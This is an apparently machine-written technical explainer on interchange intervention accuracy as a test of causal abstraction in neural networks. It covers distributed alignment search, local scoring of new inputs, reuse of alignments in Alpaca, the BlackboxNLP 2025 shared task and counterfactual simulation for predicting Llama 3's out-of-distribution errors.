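# Interchange intervention accuracy as a local test of causal abstraction

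## What the test measures and how to run it on one new input

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out. It is used to test claims that a particular part of the network holds a quantity a person would recognise, such as the running total in a sum, and that this quantity plays the same role in the network as in the person's own method. A researcher copies that part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, and uses the claim to predict the resulting output. IIA is the share of these predictions that are correct across many pairs of inputs.

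Papers usually report IIA as a single figure for a whole set of inputs. To check whether the claimed causal abstraction holds for a new input outside that set, one can run the same copying test with the new input as one of the two inputs in every pair. A correct answer on the new input is not enough to show this, because the network may have computed it in a different way.

### Activations, variables and swaps

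A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 768 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) after each of its 12 layers, and none of them is labeled with what it represents.

The test compares a network with a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. The causal model for this procedure has inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable P = X + Y, and an output O = P + Z. The hypothesis is that the network also computes P on its way to the answer and stores it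 at some site L, a chosen part of its activations. The claimed match between P and L is called an alignment.

A network that adds Y and Z first gives the same answers, so getting every sum right does not favour this hypothesis over its rivals. Training a probe, a small classifier that predicts P from the activations at L, doesn't settle much either. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

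An interchange intervention, or swap, tests the causal role directly. It needs two inputs, a source such as (4, 5, 6) and a base such as (1, 2, 3). The researcher runs the network on the source and saves the activations at L, then runs it on the base, overwrites the activations at L with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers run. Under the causal model, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, because P is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source and Z is 3 on the base. If the network outputs 12, the swap passes. An output of 6, the base's ordinary answer, would mean the change at L made no difference. An output of 15, the source's answer, would suggest that L carries the finished sum.

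The prediction depends on which input is the base. With the roles reversed, P becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the prediction is 3 + 6 = 9. The same saved total also gives different predictions with different bases, so *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, calls the result of a swap a "base-specific counterfactual outcome".

Passing the test on one pair of inputs is only weak evidence that L holds X + Y. If L actually held Y + Z, the swap above would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output would still be 12 if L held X + Y, but 15 if it held Y + Z. Ruling out the alternatives takes many pairs.

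### Causal abstraction and its graded form

Write N(b; L←s) for the network's output on base b when L holds its value from source s, and H(b; P←s) for the high-level model's output under the matching swap. The condition that swaps on P test is

N(b; L←s) = H(b; P←s) for every base b and every source s.

A high-level model with several intermediate variables has to meet the condition for each variable and for swaps that set several at once. The general idea behind the condition is causal abstraction. We can intervene on the network and then translate the result into high-level terms, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods always give the same result.

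Trained networks seldom meet an all-or-nothing condition like this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore define an approximate version from three ingredients: a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic that boils the similarities down to one number. IIA is about the plainest choice available. Similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not, and the statistic is the average:

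IIA = average, over sampled pairs (b, s), of 1{N(b; L←s) = H(b; P←s)}

where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

IIA depends on the probability distribution from which bases and sources are drawn, so the same network and alignment can score 90% under one distribution and differently under another. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

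Testing every pair is rarely practical. If each input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. For ordinary text, the number of pairs has no useful bound. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the score as an average over all ordered pairs but often used random samples instead. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the same practice.

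### Finding the site: distributed alignment search

So far L has been a set of activations that someone picked. In practice a variable often spreads over many neurons, each of which also carries other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "A and B", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its weights turn the pair of inputs by 20 degrees:

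h₁ = A cos 20° − B sin 20°
h₂ = A sin 20° + B cos 20°

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. To test whether h₁ carries A, we can take the base input (false, true) and replace its h₁ with the value from the source input (true, true). If h₁ carried A, the output would be "true", because the swap would make A true and B is already true. But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The network does encode A, but in a direction other than h₁. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate exactly A, and swapping that coordinate passes the test.

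Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for such a rotation by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains the networks themselves. Suppose the chosen layer has n activations and the researcher guesses that P takes up d dimensions. One training step then goes like this:

1. Draw a base b and a source s, and work out the high-level model's output under the swap. This output is the label.
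2. Run the network on both inputs and take the activation vectors h(b) and h(s) at the chosen layer.
3. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix R.
4. Replace d coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and leave the other n − d alone.
5. Rotate the mixed vector back and let the network finish the base run from there.
6. Compare the output with the label by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the labelled answer less probability, and adjust R to shrink it.

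Only R changes. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so the search alters which part of the activations counts as P and nothing else. If U is the n × d matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the swapped subspace, steps 3 to 5 come down to one line:

h′ = h(b) + UUᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

To form the new vector, we shift the base vector inside the subspace by the difference between the two runs and leave the rest of it unchanged. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applies DAS to the language model Llama, trains only this smaller matrix. The researcher still chooses the layer and d, and also chooses whether to restrict the alignment map to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines alignment maps that can also be nonlinear.

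DAS can do much better than picking neurons by hand. In one experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches". In the first layer, DAS found an alignment for both variables with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

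These scores are for the pairs that DAS used for training. They show that a good rotation exists for those pairs, but not how well it works on others. To measure that, a researcher has to freeze the alignment and test it on inputs that were not used to fit it.

Even a perfect score does not show that L encodes the high-level variable itself. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, IIA uses only the high-level model's output, not its inner variables or rules. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, an early language model that they tested on whether one sentence follows from another. One subspace scored 100% for the variable "this word entails that word", as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace stored the two words separately and did not encode the relation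 itself.

### Local IIA for a new input

Suppose a researcher has a frozen alignment, k reference inputs on which the alignment's swaps have already succeeded, and a new input x. The researcher should first check that the network answers x correctly in an ordinary run, since otherwise a swap could fail just because the network gets x wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps only correctly answered inputs for this reason.

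Local IIA is then IIA over the swaps that involve x. It has two versions, one for each role that x can play:

Local IIA with x as source = share of references r for which N(r; L←x) = H(r; P←x)

Local IIA with x as base = share of references r for which N(x; L←r) = H(x; P←r)

Testing a new input x against k reference inputs takes only 2k + 1 runs if the researcher has stored the references' activations in advance. One run records the activations of x. Another k runs test x as the source, by patching its activations into runs on the references. The last k test x as the base, by patching the references' stored activations into runs on x.

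When x is the source, the value at L comes from x and everything else comes from a reference input, for which the researcher already knows that the later layers use L as P. A pass means that the run on x put the correct total at L, in a form the later layers can use. So this version tests whether the network writes P at L when it processes x.

Using x as the base tests whether the network reads the variable at L. The value at L comes from a reference and is already known to work, while the rest of the computation comes from x. A pass means that the later layers take the total from L when they process x.

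Suppose x is (2, 7, 4), with an ordinary answer of 13, and we test it with 20 references. If 18 of the 20 swaps pass with x as the source and 9 pass with x as the base, the local scores are 90% and 45%.

The run on x evidently leaves a usable 9 at L, because in 18 other runs the network added that run's own Z to it. But when the researcher overwrites that 9 with another total, the output changes to match in fewer than half the cases. The outputs of the 11 failed runs can help explain why. If they were still 13, the network probably also gets its total for x from somewhere else, perhaps a second copy of P at another site, or has memorised the answer. If they were assorted wrong numbers, the swap may have damaged the run. Pooling the two directions gives 27 passes out of 40, or 67.5%, which hides the difference between 18 passes out of 20 when x supplies the total and 9 out of 20 when x receives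 one.

Existing definitions tend to combine the results of the two swap directions. Li and colleagues call a pair of inputs interchange-consistent only if the swaps pass both ways. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) test GPT-2 small on sums of three numbers and give each pair a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 when zero, one or both of its swaps pass. The average weight of all pairs that contain x equals the average of x's two local scores when every other input is used as a reference. These weights are a convenient starting point for a local test, but a weight of 0.5 does not show which direction failed.

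Local IIA can also determine whether the all-or-nothing condition extends to a new input x. Suppose the condition holds for every pair from a set of m inputs. Adding x creates 2m + 1 new ordered pairs: x as source for each of the m, x as base for each of the m, and x paired with itself, which is the ordinary run. The condition therefore extends to x exactly when the ordinary answer is right and both local scores are 100% with the whole set as references. For the 1,000 sums, this takes 2,001 checks instead of another million. A test with 20 references estimates the two scores from a sample, so the result, like any IIA figure, depends on how the researcher drew that sample.

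### How a global score hides a local failure

One might hope to skip all this when the global score is high enough. Suppose a share q of inputs fails every swap it enters, as source or as base, while all other swaps pass. A randomly drawn pair passes only if neither input belongs to the failing share. With base and source drawn independently,

global IIA = (1 − q) × (1 − q) = (1 − q)²

If q is 1%, the alignment is worthless for one input in a hundred, but global IIA is 98.01%, which most readers would take as nearly perfect. If q is 5%, global IIA is 90.25%. If the bad inputs fail in one direction only, global IIA is higher, at 1 − q.

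Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a made-up graph of eight sums, in which every number is 1 or 2 and lines connect the inputs whose swaps pass. The input (2, 2, 1) has no lines. Even if all the other pairs passed, the score would be 21 out of 28 pairs, or 75%, so the failure would be hard to miss. Among 1,000 sums, one such input would still leave the score at 99.8%.

A global IIA of 98% could also result from every input failing 2% of its swaps, which would be harmless for many purposes. Distinguishing the two situations requires scores for individual inputs.

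### Informative swaps

Some swaps pass regardless of what L contains. If the base is (2, 7, 4) and the source is (3, 6, 1), both have P = 9, so the high-level model predicts 13, the same answer the network would have given without the swap. This swap would pass even if the alignment picked a part of the network with no influence on the output. A swap is informative when the high-level model predicts a changed output, because such an alignment would then fail.

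For sums this is a minor nuisance, since two random inputs have the same X + Y only about 6.7% of the time. With yes/no variables, it can affect most of the swaps. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues contains a small network that computes "A and B" without error and has an IIA of 81.25%. Swapping each of two variables for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps, and 26 pass. Only eight of the 32 are informative, meaning they can detect an alignment that does nothing, and four of those eight pass. Such an alignment would pass the other 24 and score 75%, only about six points less than the network.

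Uninformative swaps are still somewhat useful because they can fail. In this network, two of the six failures are swaps that should not have changed the answer.

Uninformative swaps can distort a local score more because it is based on few swaps. In the invented example where x passed 9 out of 20 swaps as base, suppose nine of the references had the same total as x, which is 9. All nine passes could then be uninformative, and the real result would be 0 out of 11. That would be an odd coincidence with sums, since only 8% of inputs have that total, but a yes/no variable that is true half the time would be expected to match in about nine of 20 references. A report of a local score should therefore include the number of informative swaps.

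### Which states swaps can reach

The activations at L are continuous, and a researcher could set them to any values, but a swap only sets them to values that some actual input produced. Geiger and colleagues likewise define the translation from activations to values of P only for activations that occur on some input. For example, the activations at L on (4, 5, 6) stand for 9. If two inputs with different values of P produced identical activations at L, the translation would have to assign two values to the same activations, and the alignment would fail.

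In February 2026, Lorenz and Tull defined the resulting relation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* and called it interchange abstraction. It is weaker than constructive abstraction, the standard strong notion, which requires the network and the high-level model to agree under every setting of the aligned activations. Interchange abstraction requires agreement only for settings that arise from the network's own inputs. Even an IIA of 100% over all possible pairs establishes only this weaker relation.

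The run on a new input x may produce a value at L that no earlier input produced, so no earlier swap has tested it, however high the global score was. Using x as a source tests that value, and using x as a base tests how later layers use values from the reference inputs in a new context. In both cases, each half of the mixed state comes from a real run, although the combination may be one that no single input would produce.

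## Reusing an alignment on changed prompts in Alpaca

Researchers began testing alignments on inputs other than those that produced them in 2023, when *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues) applied an extended form of DAS to Alpaca. A Stanford team had made this 7-billion-parameter language model by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Earlier work of this kind had dealt with small networks trained for one task. After finding a good alignment, Wu and colleagues worried that it might depend on the prompts they had picked, so they changed the prompts and measured IIA again.

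A researcher can reuse an alignment on new prompts by freezing it and running swaps, or refit it by repeating the search on those prompts and reporting how high IIA gets. Refitting may find a different subspace, so a high score shows only that some part of the network can play the variable's role on the new prompts. Testing whether the original claim still holds requires reusing the original alignment.

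### The price task and four ways to solve it

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between two given prices and no otherwise, then gives an amount between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The two prices are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca makes too many mistakes on narrower and wider ranges. Within these limits, it answers 85% of prompts correctly. The open models of the time could not do most of the other reasoning tasks the authors tried well enough.

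Write A and B for the lower and upper price and x for the amount. Wu and colleagues proposed four high-level causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- Left Boundary has one true/false variable, "x is above A". Its output step compares x with B.
- Left and Right Boundary has two such variables, "x is above A" and "x is below B", and answers yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance computes the mid-point (A + B)/2 and answers yes if x is no further from it than half the width of the bracket. The aligned variable is the mid-point.
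- Bracket Identity keeps A and B together as a single variable and leaves the whole comparison to the output step.

These models give the same answers to ordinary prompts but can predict different answers after a swap. In one example from the paper, the base has 1.50 dollars and the bracket 2.50 to 7.50, and the source has 9.50 dollars and the bracket 3.50 to 8.50. The right answer to both prompts is no. Left Boundary's variable is true on the source, since 9.50 is above 3.50. Copying it into the base makes the model treat 1.50 as above the lower bound, and 1.50 is also below 7.50, so the prediction becomes yes. Under Bracket Identity, the swap would compare 1.50 with the source's bracket, and the prediction would stay no. If a site carries the left-boundary check, swapping in its value from the source must therefore change the base answer from no to yes.

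### Learning the size of the subspace

In plain DAS, the researcher must choose d, the number of dimensions the variable takes up. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so trying every value of d would take 4,096 searches per site. Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues' extension, learns d together with the rotation.

After the rotation R, the coordinates stand in a fixed order from 1 to 4,096, and the variable gets the stretch between two boundaries, u and v. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because moving it slightly would usually change nothing. Boundless DAS therefore starts with blurred boundaries. Coordinate k takes a share M_k of its value from the source and the rest from the base:

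M_k = σ((k − u)/β) × σ((v − k)/β)

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − M) ∘ R h(b) + M ∘ R h(s)]

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, β sets the amount of blur, and ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Suppose u is 0 and v is 300. With β at 50, coordinate 200 takes 86% of its value from the source and coordinate 400 takes 12%. Moving v a little changes both shares, and the effect on the output shows whether a wider or narrower stretch would improve it. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, where coordinate 299 comes almost entirely from the source and coordinate 301 almost entirely from the base. Scoring rounds every share to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from ordinary swaps.

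In runs that found an alignment, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In the failed runs, that share shrank to zero.

### Scores and controls

Wu and colleagues searched for alignments at seven layers, for every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. Each search used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. They tested on a separate set of 1,000 examples and kept the best of three random starts. For each high-level model, they report the highest IIA at any site as the main result.

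| High-level model | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Left and Right Boundary | 86% | 50% |
| Mid-point Distance | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket Identity | 72% | 60% |

The baselines differ because swaps on the mid-point or the bracket change the predicted answer less often, so a useless alignment passes more of them. The two boundary models score 36 to 40 points above these baselines, while the mid-point and bracket models score only 10 to 12 points above them. The low scores do not prove that Alpaca lacks a mid-point variable, because, as the authors acknowledge, their search could miss a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way.

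Left Boundary's 90% is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. This can happen because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state and corrects an answer it would have got wrong.

Wu and colleagues also scored Left and Right Boundary separately on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly and on 1,000 that it answers wrongly, which amounts to a local IIA for two regions of the input space. The IIA was 88% on the correct prompts and 71% on the wrong ones. They compare the 71% with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it errs. But zero is too low a baseline. On a yes/no task, an alignment that does nothing leaves the wrong answer in place, and that answer matches the prediction whenever the swap is informative. If about half the swaps are informative, as the 50% baseline implies, such an alignment would score around 50% on the wrong prompts. The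 71% is still about 20 points higher.

Two controls tested whether the search itself was producing the scores. At one of the best sites, in layer 10 shortly after the amount, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut IIA for Left and Right Boundary from 83% to 53%. The other control ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The search still reached 69% at some tokens, slightly above the 66% from always predicting the more common answer. It had found directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could do the same for "dog" and "give". The IIA of this alignment from the random-weight model fell to 0% under the prompt changes used on Alpaca.

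That fall is a good reason to reuse alignments on new prompts. The alignment's 69% was about as high as the real Alpaca's score for Mid-point Distance, and only testing on new prompts showed that it did not reflect a real mechanism in the model.

### Three changes of prompt

| Change | High-level model | Status of the alignment | IIA before | IIA after | Accuracy on changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
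| New price bracket | Left Boundary | Refitted on one bracket, then frozen | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant opening sentence | Left and Right Boundary | Apparently frozen | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| "True/False" for "yes/no" | Left and Right Boundary | Frozen | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The main alignments were trained on prompts with random brackets, so testing them on another bracket would not have tested them on anything new. For the bracket test, the authors therefore trained a new alignment on prompts that all said "between 5.49 dollars and 8.49 dollars". The resulting 94% is a refitting score and shows that a good alignment exists for this bracket. They then measured reuse by freezing the rotation and testing it on prompts with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51, where it scored 95%.

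The meaning of the 95% depends on what a wrong alignment would have scored. Suppose that base and source amounts are independent and uniform between 0.00 and 9.99, and that the network makes no errors. An alignment that carried the finished answer instead of the left-boundary check would pass 83% of swaps on the first bracket but only 62% on the second. The new bracket is therefore much better at exposing this mistake, and Alpaca's alignment scored no lower on it. An alignment that did nothing would rise from 59% to 74%, because only about a quarter of the swaps on the second bracket are informative. A frozen alignment's score can rise on new inputs simply because the test is easier, so the baseline needs recalculating each time.

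For the second test, the authors had GPT-4 write 20 short sentences, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams", and put them in front of the prompt. This adds distracting content and moves the price question later in the input. IIA fell by three points to 83%, close to Alpaca's accuracy of 84%. The paper says the alignment transfers to these prompts, which implies that the rotation stayed fixed, but it describes the procedure explicitly only for the brackets. If the authors refitted the rotation, the 83% would show only that an equally good alignment exists when an unrelated sentence comes first.

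The change of output format is the most revealing of the three. Wu and colleagues trained the alignment on prompts that asked for "yes" or "no" and tested it on prompts that asked for "True" or "False". The highest IIA was again 83%, and scores across layers and tokens mostly followed the original pattern. But at the last token in the top three layers, the frozen alignment did worse than before. Wu and colleagues conclude that this is where Alpaca combines the boundary checks with the words it is about to output. An alignment learned there on "yes" and "no" partly captures those words, so it fits less well when they change. Further from the output, the network seems to represent the checks in a way that does not depend on the answer's wording.

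Here the frozen alignment revealed a real limit of a claim, but the highest IIA over all sites did not reflect it. That number shows only that at least one site still works after the change, and it may not be the site that worked best before. Wu and colleagues partly make up for this by reporting correlations between the old and new maps of scores, which range from 0.87 for the new output format to 0.99 for the irrelevant sentences. To check a claim about one particular site, a researcher would want that site's own score before and after the change.

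The bracket and output-format tests are local checks of a frozen alignment for a region, and the irrelevant-sentence test probably is too. Unlike the test with reference inputs, they seem to take both base and source from the changed prompts. Suppose the subspace encoded "above A" as +1 for the old bracket and as −1 for the new one. Swaps among new prompts would still pass, because the later layers would decode the reversed sign correctly, but swaps between an old prompt and a new one would fail. The 95% therefore shows that the same subspace encodes the check for both brackets, but not that a given activation in it has the same meaning for both.

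None of the three tests scores individual prompts, though later work on the price task in Llama 3 does. Researchers have since found that swaps in this setup can create divergent activations, meaning activations that no ordinary prompt would produce.

### Held-out testing since then

Testing on held-out inputs is standard in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025. In one of its two tracks, researchers try to locate given variables in language models, and their results are scored by IIA, under the name faithfulness. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for a public competition that year.

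BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) required entrants to submit a trained alignment map, its inverse and the token positions where it applies. The organisers then ran the swaps on a private test set, so entrants had to reuse their maps without refitting them to the test inputs. The benchmark also fixes which inputs are paired, so all entries are tested on the same intervention distribution.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the variable track, with two methods. Both methods extend DAS by passing the mixed features through a non-linear function during training, and one also adds a small neural network at that step. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B and show the average IIA over layers in percent, with the best layer in parentheses. "Whole vector" means swapping all the activations at the site, without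 looking for a subspace.

| Variable | Whole vector | DAS | Better of the two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| Carried one in two-digit addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
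| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 95 (100) |

The perfect scores in the last row are the least impressive, because swapping the whole vector achieves them too. Once the network has worked out its answer, copying the whole vector copies the answer. The multiple-choice test set also has only 50 questions, so the gap between 91% and 94% in the row above could easily be chance. Progress is clearer on the city variables, where the new methods beat DAS by 6 to 15 points at the best layer. The carried 1 remains hard to locate despite 34,400 training examples. In Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, no method exceeded 44% on it.

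Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps are flexible enough to find variables that the network does not use, and they ask for more controls. A private test set does not remove this worry, because a map that has learned to compute the variable itself could also do so on new inputs of the same kind.

The private inputs come from the same tasks as the training data, and the organisers describe a deliberate difference for only one task. In that task, the model has to work out who received something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the private version uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. This is a mild distribution shift, about as large as Wu and colleagues' change of bracket. The competition could have shown how well frozen alignments work under this shift, but the team in the variable track submitted nothing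 for that task.

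## Scoring one new input at a time in Llama 3

The tests on Alpaca gave each batch of changed prompts a single score. To score one prompt, a researcher can use it as the source in every swap and average over many bases. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* and call it counterfactual simulation. It is the closest existing procedure to a local test with reference inputs, but they wanted to predict whether a language model had answered an unfamiliar prompt correctly when nobody had graded the answer.

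They argue that a language model that answers familiar prompts correctly probably has a systematic way of solving them, which a high-level causal model can describe. If the language model solves a new prompt in the same way, it will probably get that one right too. Testing whether the causal model's variables are still in place on the new prompt can therefore help predict whether the language model will answer correctly. Most of the experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024.

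### One run on the indirect object task

The indirect object task, which received no entries in the variable track of the BlackboxNLP competition, is to name the person who receives something. A typical prompt is "Then, William and Elizabeth were working at the school. William decided to give a computer to", and the right answer is Elizabeth, the name that occurs only once. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the "first" or "second" name in the opening pair. Its output step looks up the name in that position. In Llama 3, this variable is aligned with a 256-dimensional subspace at the last token of the repeated name's second occurrence, in layers 9 to 12.

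One of the unfamiliar versions replaces the English names with those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. Suppose the new input x says that Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu were working at the school and that Li Qingzhao decided to give a computer to someone. The answer is Ouyang Xiu, so the position is "second". Counterfactual simulation scores x as follows:

1. Run the model on x and save the activations in the aligned subspace.
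2. Pick a reference input, a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly. In this example it is "Then, Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a book to", where the answer is Mary and the position is "first".
3. Run the reference, overwrite its subspace with the saved activations, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction. With the position now "second", the prediction is John.
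5. Repeat with k references and record the share of matches.

John would then be giving the book to himself, which the model would be unlikely to write without the swap. If nine of ten references produce the expected name, x scores 0.9. This score is local IIA with x as the source, though the value of P on x can come from either the prompt or the model's own answer to it.

In about half of randomly drawn references, the answer is already in second position, so a swap from x should change nothing. An alignment that carried no information would therefore score about 0.5 on every prompt. A score near 0 means that the subspace reliably delivers the opposite position.

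Huang and colleagues justify the averaging in terms of probability. Call the content of the aligned subspace V, everything else in the activations at that site B (for background), and the output Y. Since V comes from x and B from an unrelated reference, the two are independent, and averaging over references estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

A high score means that the expected answer follows from V across many backgrounds, but those backgrounds all come from familiar prompts and do not include the background of x.

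There are two ways to compare outputs. The simpler one averages the model's log-probabilities for the first n tokens of the expected answer. The other, called output mapping, lets the model write its answer and then extracts the relevant part with text-matching rules that must be written for each task, such as a search for "yes" or "no".

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier research and fitted the alignments with DAS, using 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts for each task.

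| Task | Aligned variable | Site in Llama 3 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Position of the answer | Second occurrence of the repeated name, layers 9–12 | 256 |
| Price | Two checks, one for each end of the bracket | Integer part of the item's price, layers 8–12 | 1 |
| City to country (RAVEL) | Country | Last token of the city, layers 13–14 | 1,024 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Position of the chosen option | Last token of the prompt, layer 17 | 4 |
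| Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Last token of the prompt, layer 18 | 4 |

The price task is the one from Alpaca, with prices up to 20 dollars. RAVEL is a dataset for testing whether researchers can separate different facts about the same thing inside a model, such as a city's country and its language. This version has 3,125 cities in 158 countries. MMLU is a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In the last task, the model must pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books when a user asks which book a passage comes from, so a correct answer does not reveal the book.

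Each task has two distribution shifts that make the model less accurate without changing the method for solving the task. The authors looked for shifts that cause errors because they needed errors to test whether they could predict them. They also excluded outputs that their rules could not classify as right or wrong, which made up less than 10% of the total for any prompt they kept. A monitor in ordinary use would also have to handle those outputs.

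The test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Success is measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three right answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.1. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

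The baselines were confidence scores, which use the probability that the model gives to its own output, and correctness probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. The probes used activations either at the last token of the prompt or in the background outside the aligned subspace.

### Where it won and where it lost

The table gives AUC under each shift. "Confidence" uses the probabilities of the first output tokens without rescaling them. "Best baseline" is the highest AUC among all the confidence scores and the two kinds of probe. The figures for counterfactual simulation use output mapping.

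| Shift | Model's accuracy, % | Confidence | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: lira sign for dollar sign | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Price: typos | 96 → 80 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Indirect object: rephrased as a story | 98 → 71 | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| RAVEL: different template language | 90 → 86 | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
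| RAVEL: misleading examples | 90 → 78 | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B" | 65 → 60 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU: distracting fifth option | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96 | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased request | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. On three of those (typos, the different template language and the rephrased Harry Potter request), it beat the best baseline by only about three points, which could easily be due to variation between the three random splits of the data.

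The method did worse on longer Harry Potter passages than a confidence score that looks only at the tokens containing the answer. On the renamed MMLU options, it did worse than a probe at the last token of the prompt, which was the right place to read from because the aligned variable in MMLU is also located there.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 13.84% over prior baselines. This corresponds to the difference in AUC points between counterfactual simulation, which averages 0.86 over the ten shifts, and plain confidence, which averages 0.72. The comparison is reasonable because no other single baseline has a higher average than plain confidence. The gain over the best baseline for each shift is smaller, about six points, but using that baseline would require knowing in advance which one works best.

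The gain also depends on the output mapping. With the first-tokens version, the average AUC falls to 0.81 and the advantage on the lira prompts disappears, with an AUC of 0.624 against 0.631 for confidence. Llama 3 answers the price question in free text, and the authors read up to 98 tokens of it. Output probabilities over a long explanation depend heavily on wording, which has little to do with whether the item is in the bracket.

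Counterfactual simulation has a much smaller advantage on familiar prompts. It leads on the indirect object task and RAVEL, but a probe at the last token has a higher AUC on the price task (0.955 to 0.907) and on Harry Potter (0.940 to 0.919). The probe's AUC on the price task drops to 0.627 when the currency sign changes, presumably because it had learned to recognise something that accompanied errors on dollar prompts but not on lira prompts.

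A more detailed experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the shift. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and simulation and the best confidence score were level at about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%. The best confidence score fell to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93. (The misleading examples in the table are also from Suriname, judging by the matching AUCs, although the accuracy listed there is the one for Panama.)

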